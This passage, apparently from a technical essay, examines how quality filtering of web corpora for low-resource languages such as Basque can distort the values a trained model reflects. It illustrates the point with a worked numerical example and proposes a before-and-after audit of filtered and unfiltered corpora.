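Better-rated text doesn't always produce a better model, though, even on ordinary tests. For *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) built EusCrawl, a Basque corpus, from 33 hand-picked websites. Native speakers read 100 documents each from EusCrawl and two filtered versions of Common Crawl, mC4 and CC100, without knowing which corpus a document came from. They rated 66 percent of the EusCrawl documents as high quality, compared with less than 33 percent from either of the other two.

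The researchers then trained the same kind of model on each corpus and on the Basque Wikipedia. The scores are averages over five rounds of task training:

| Training corpus | Size (million tokens) | Topic | Sentiment | Stance | Names | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 57.4 | 86.8 | 34.6 | 66.5 |
| mC4 | 1,004 | 75.3 | 80.4 | 59.1 | 86.0 | 35.2 | 67.2 |
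| CC100 | 416 | 76.2 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 85.2 | 35.8 | 67.9 |
| Wikipedia | 66 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 71.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |

EusCrawl had twice the share of good documents, but its average score was slightly lower than that of either noisier corpus. CC100 is almost exactly the same size as EusCrawl, so size can't explain the result. *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* reports something similar for other European languages. Linguists rated CC100 and one other corpus lower than the rest, yet CC100 produced the best models, even when every corpus was cut to the same size.

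Training on EusCrawl gave the lowest scores of the three large corpora on sentiment and stance, the two tests that come closest to measuring how well a model judges what people approve of. Artetxe and colleagues attribute this to the corpus's subject matter. About 84 percent of EusCrawl comes from news and other media and the rest from Wikipedia, while the tests use tweets. The 6-point gap to CC100 on stance is only borderline evidence because the scores varied a lot between rounds, but it is what one would expect if selecting well-edited sites removes the places where people argue.

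The study covers one language and tests only understanding, and the researchers note that quality may matter more when a model writes text. The model never had to give its own judgement in the tests. The results therefore show that neither readers' ratings nor task scores can replace a test of the model's values, and they leave open whether low-quality text harms those values.

Some evidence also suggests that strict filtering helps little more than mild filtering. Oepen and colleagues scored each document with a set of rules and trained Spanish models on the highest-scoring text, the lowest-scoring text and a random selection. The lowest-scoring text produced clearly worse models, but the highest-scoring text was not clearly better than the random selection, perhaps because it was less varied. Results for French were similar. Both languages have far more text than Basque or Swahili, but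 if the pattern holds in smaller languages, developers could remove only the worst pages and get most of the measurable benefit with less risk of losing informal writing.

### How a good average can hide two errors

Suppose that a corpus in some language has 1,000 pages. Machines translated 600 of them from English, speakers wrote 300 in a formal style, and speakers wrote 100 informally. A filter then keeps these pages:

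| | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | 600 | 60 | 90% |
| Formal native | 300 | 285 | 5% |
| Informal native | 100 | 35 | 65% |
| Total | 1,000 | 380 | 62% |

The filter cuts the machine-translated share from 60 to 16 percent, but it also raises the formal share of the native text from 75 to 89 percent, because it deletes informal native pages at 13 times the rate of formal ones. A developer who read the 620 deleted pages would find that 540 of them, or 87 percent, were machine-translated, and might not notice that 65 of the other 80 were informal.

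The effect on values depends on who holds which view. The next table gives invented figures for the share of pages that support each of two statements. The target is that share among all 400 native pages before filtering.

| Statement | Translated | Formal native | Informal native | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents should choose a spouse | 20% | 65% | 25% | 55% | 34% | 54% |
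| People should lend money to relatives who ask | 20% | 25% | 85% | 40% | 28% | 30% |

On marriage, the filter appears to have fixed the problem, because 54 percent is almost exactly the target. In fact, two errors cancel. The loss of informal pages raises agreement among the remaining native pages to

$$\frac{285\times 65+35\times 25}{320}=60.6$$

percent, and the leftover translations pull it back down to 54. A better filter that removed the last 60 translated pages would leave the corpus almost 6 points too favorable to the parents, compared with an error of less than 1 point now.

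The translated pages and the formal native pages contain mostly the same views on lending, so replacing translations with formal native text changes little. The filter removes nine tenths of the translations but narrows the gap between the corpus and the target only from 12 points to 10. An auditor who asked only about marriage would have concluded that the distortion was gone.

### A before-and-after test

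An auditor needs the text from both before and after filtering to find out which of these things has happened in a real corpus. Penedo and colleagues have published FineWeb-2 in both forms, which makes the test possible for many languages. The pre-filter version already lacks the pages discarded by language identification and duplicate removal, so an auditor has to go back to Common Crawl to check those stages. For HPLT's fourth release, Oepen and colleagues planned to publish the complete collection from before duplicate removal and filtering.

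1. **Compare the sources.** Match web addresses to publishers in both versions and calculate each publisher's share, separately for subjects such as family, religion and politics. A church's share of the whole corpus may barely change while its share of the pages about marriage doubles.

2. **Read what the filter removed.** Draw 400 random pages from the unfiltered version and have speakers classify each one as translated, formal native or informal native, without knowing whether the filter kept it. Then calculate the removal rate for each group. In the example, the sample would contain about 40 informal native pages, and the 95 percent interval for their removal rate would run from about 50 to 80 percent. That is wide, but easily distinguishable from the 5 percent for formal pages. The speakers should also note dialect and any judgement that a page expresses, as in the corpus audit.

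3. **Train on both versions.** Continue the pretraining of one open model on the unfiltered text, and of an identical copy on the filtered text, for the same number of tokens. The filtered corpus is smaller, so its copy will see each page more often. A third copy, trained on a random part of the unfiltered text that is as small as the filtered version, shows how much of any change comes from this repetition. A fourth, trained on pages that speakers have confirmed as native, with formal and informal writing in their original proportions, supplies the reference. Every copy needs the same post-training and at least three runs.

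4. **Ask value questions.** Use several wordings and control questions, as in the comparison between languages. Include subjects on which formal and informal writers disagree in the sample, because those are the ones on which a filter is most likely to replace one error with another.

5. **Set the standard before training.** The auditor might decide, for example, that the filter has fixed the distortion on a subject if the filtered copy's answers are within 5 percentage points of the reference copy's, with the whole 90 percent confidence interval inside that range. The filter has to pass on every subject. An average across subjects could hide opposite errors, as the leftover translations did on marriage.

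A small test will usually find no significant difference, even if there is one. A test with 200 independent answers from each copy would miss a real gap of 5 points about five times in six. Showing that the gap is smaller than 5 points takes about 1,700 answers from each copy on each subject, assuming there is really no gap. If that is too many, the auditor can widen the permitted range, but should do so before seeing any results.

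Different outcomes call for different repairs:

| Outcome | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The filtered copy matches the reference on every subject, and removal rates are similar across groups | The filter has reduced the distortion | Repeat the test when the filter or the crawl changes |
| It matches on some subjects only, and removal rates differ widely | The filter has replaced one distortion with another | Restore the native pages it removed most often |
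| Test scores improve, but the value answers don't move | The distortion comes from pages that survive, or from transfer from English | Examine the surviving publishers, then vary the English text |
| The random-subset copy changes as much as the filtered one | The model is reacting to the amount of text or to repetition | Use a milder filter or a shorter training run |

Restoring pages can make one answer worse while improving the corpus. If the developer in the example puts back all 65 informal pages, agreement on lending rises from 30 to 38 percent, close to the target of 40. Agreement on marriage falls from 54 to 50 percent, further from its target, because the loss of those pages had been offsetting the effect of the leftover translations. The larger of the two errors still halves, from 10 points to 5. Most of the remaining error comes from the 60 translated pages, which a better detector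 could remove.
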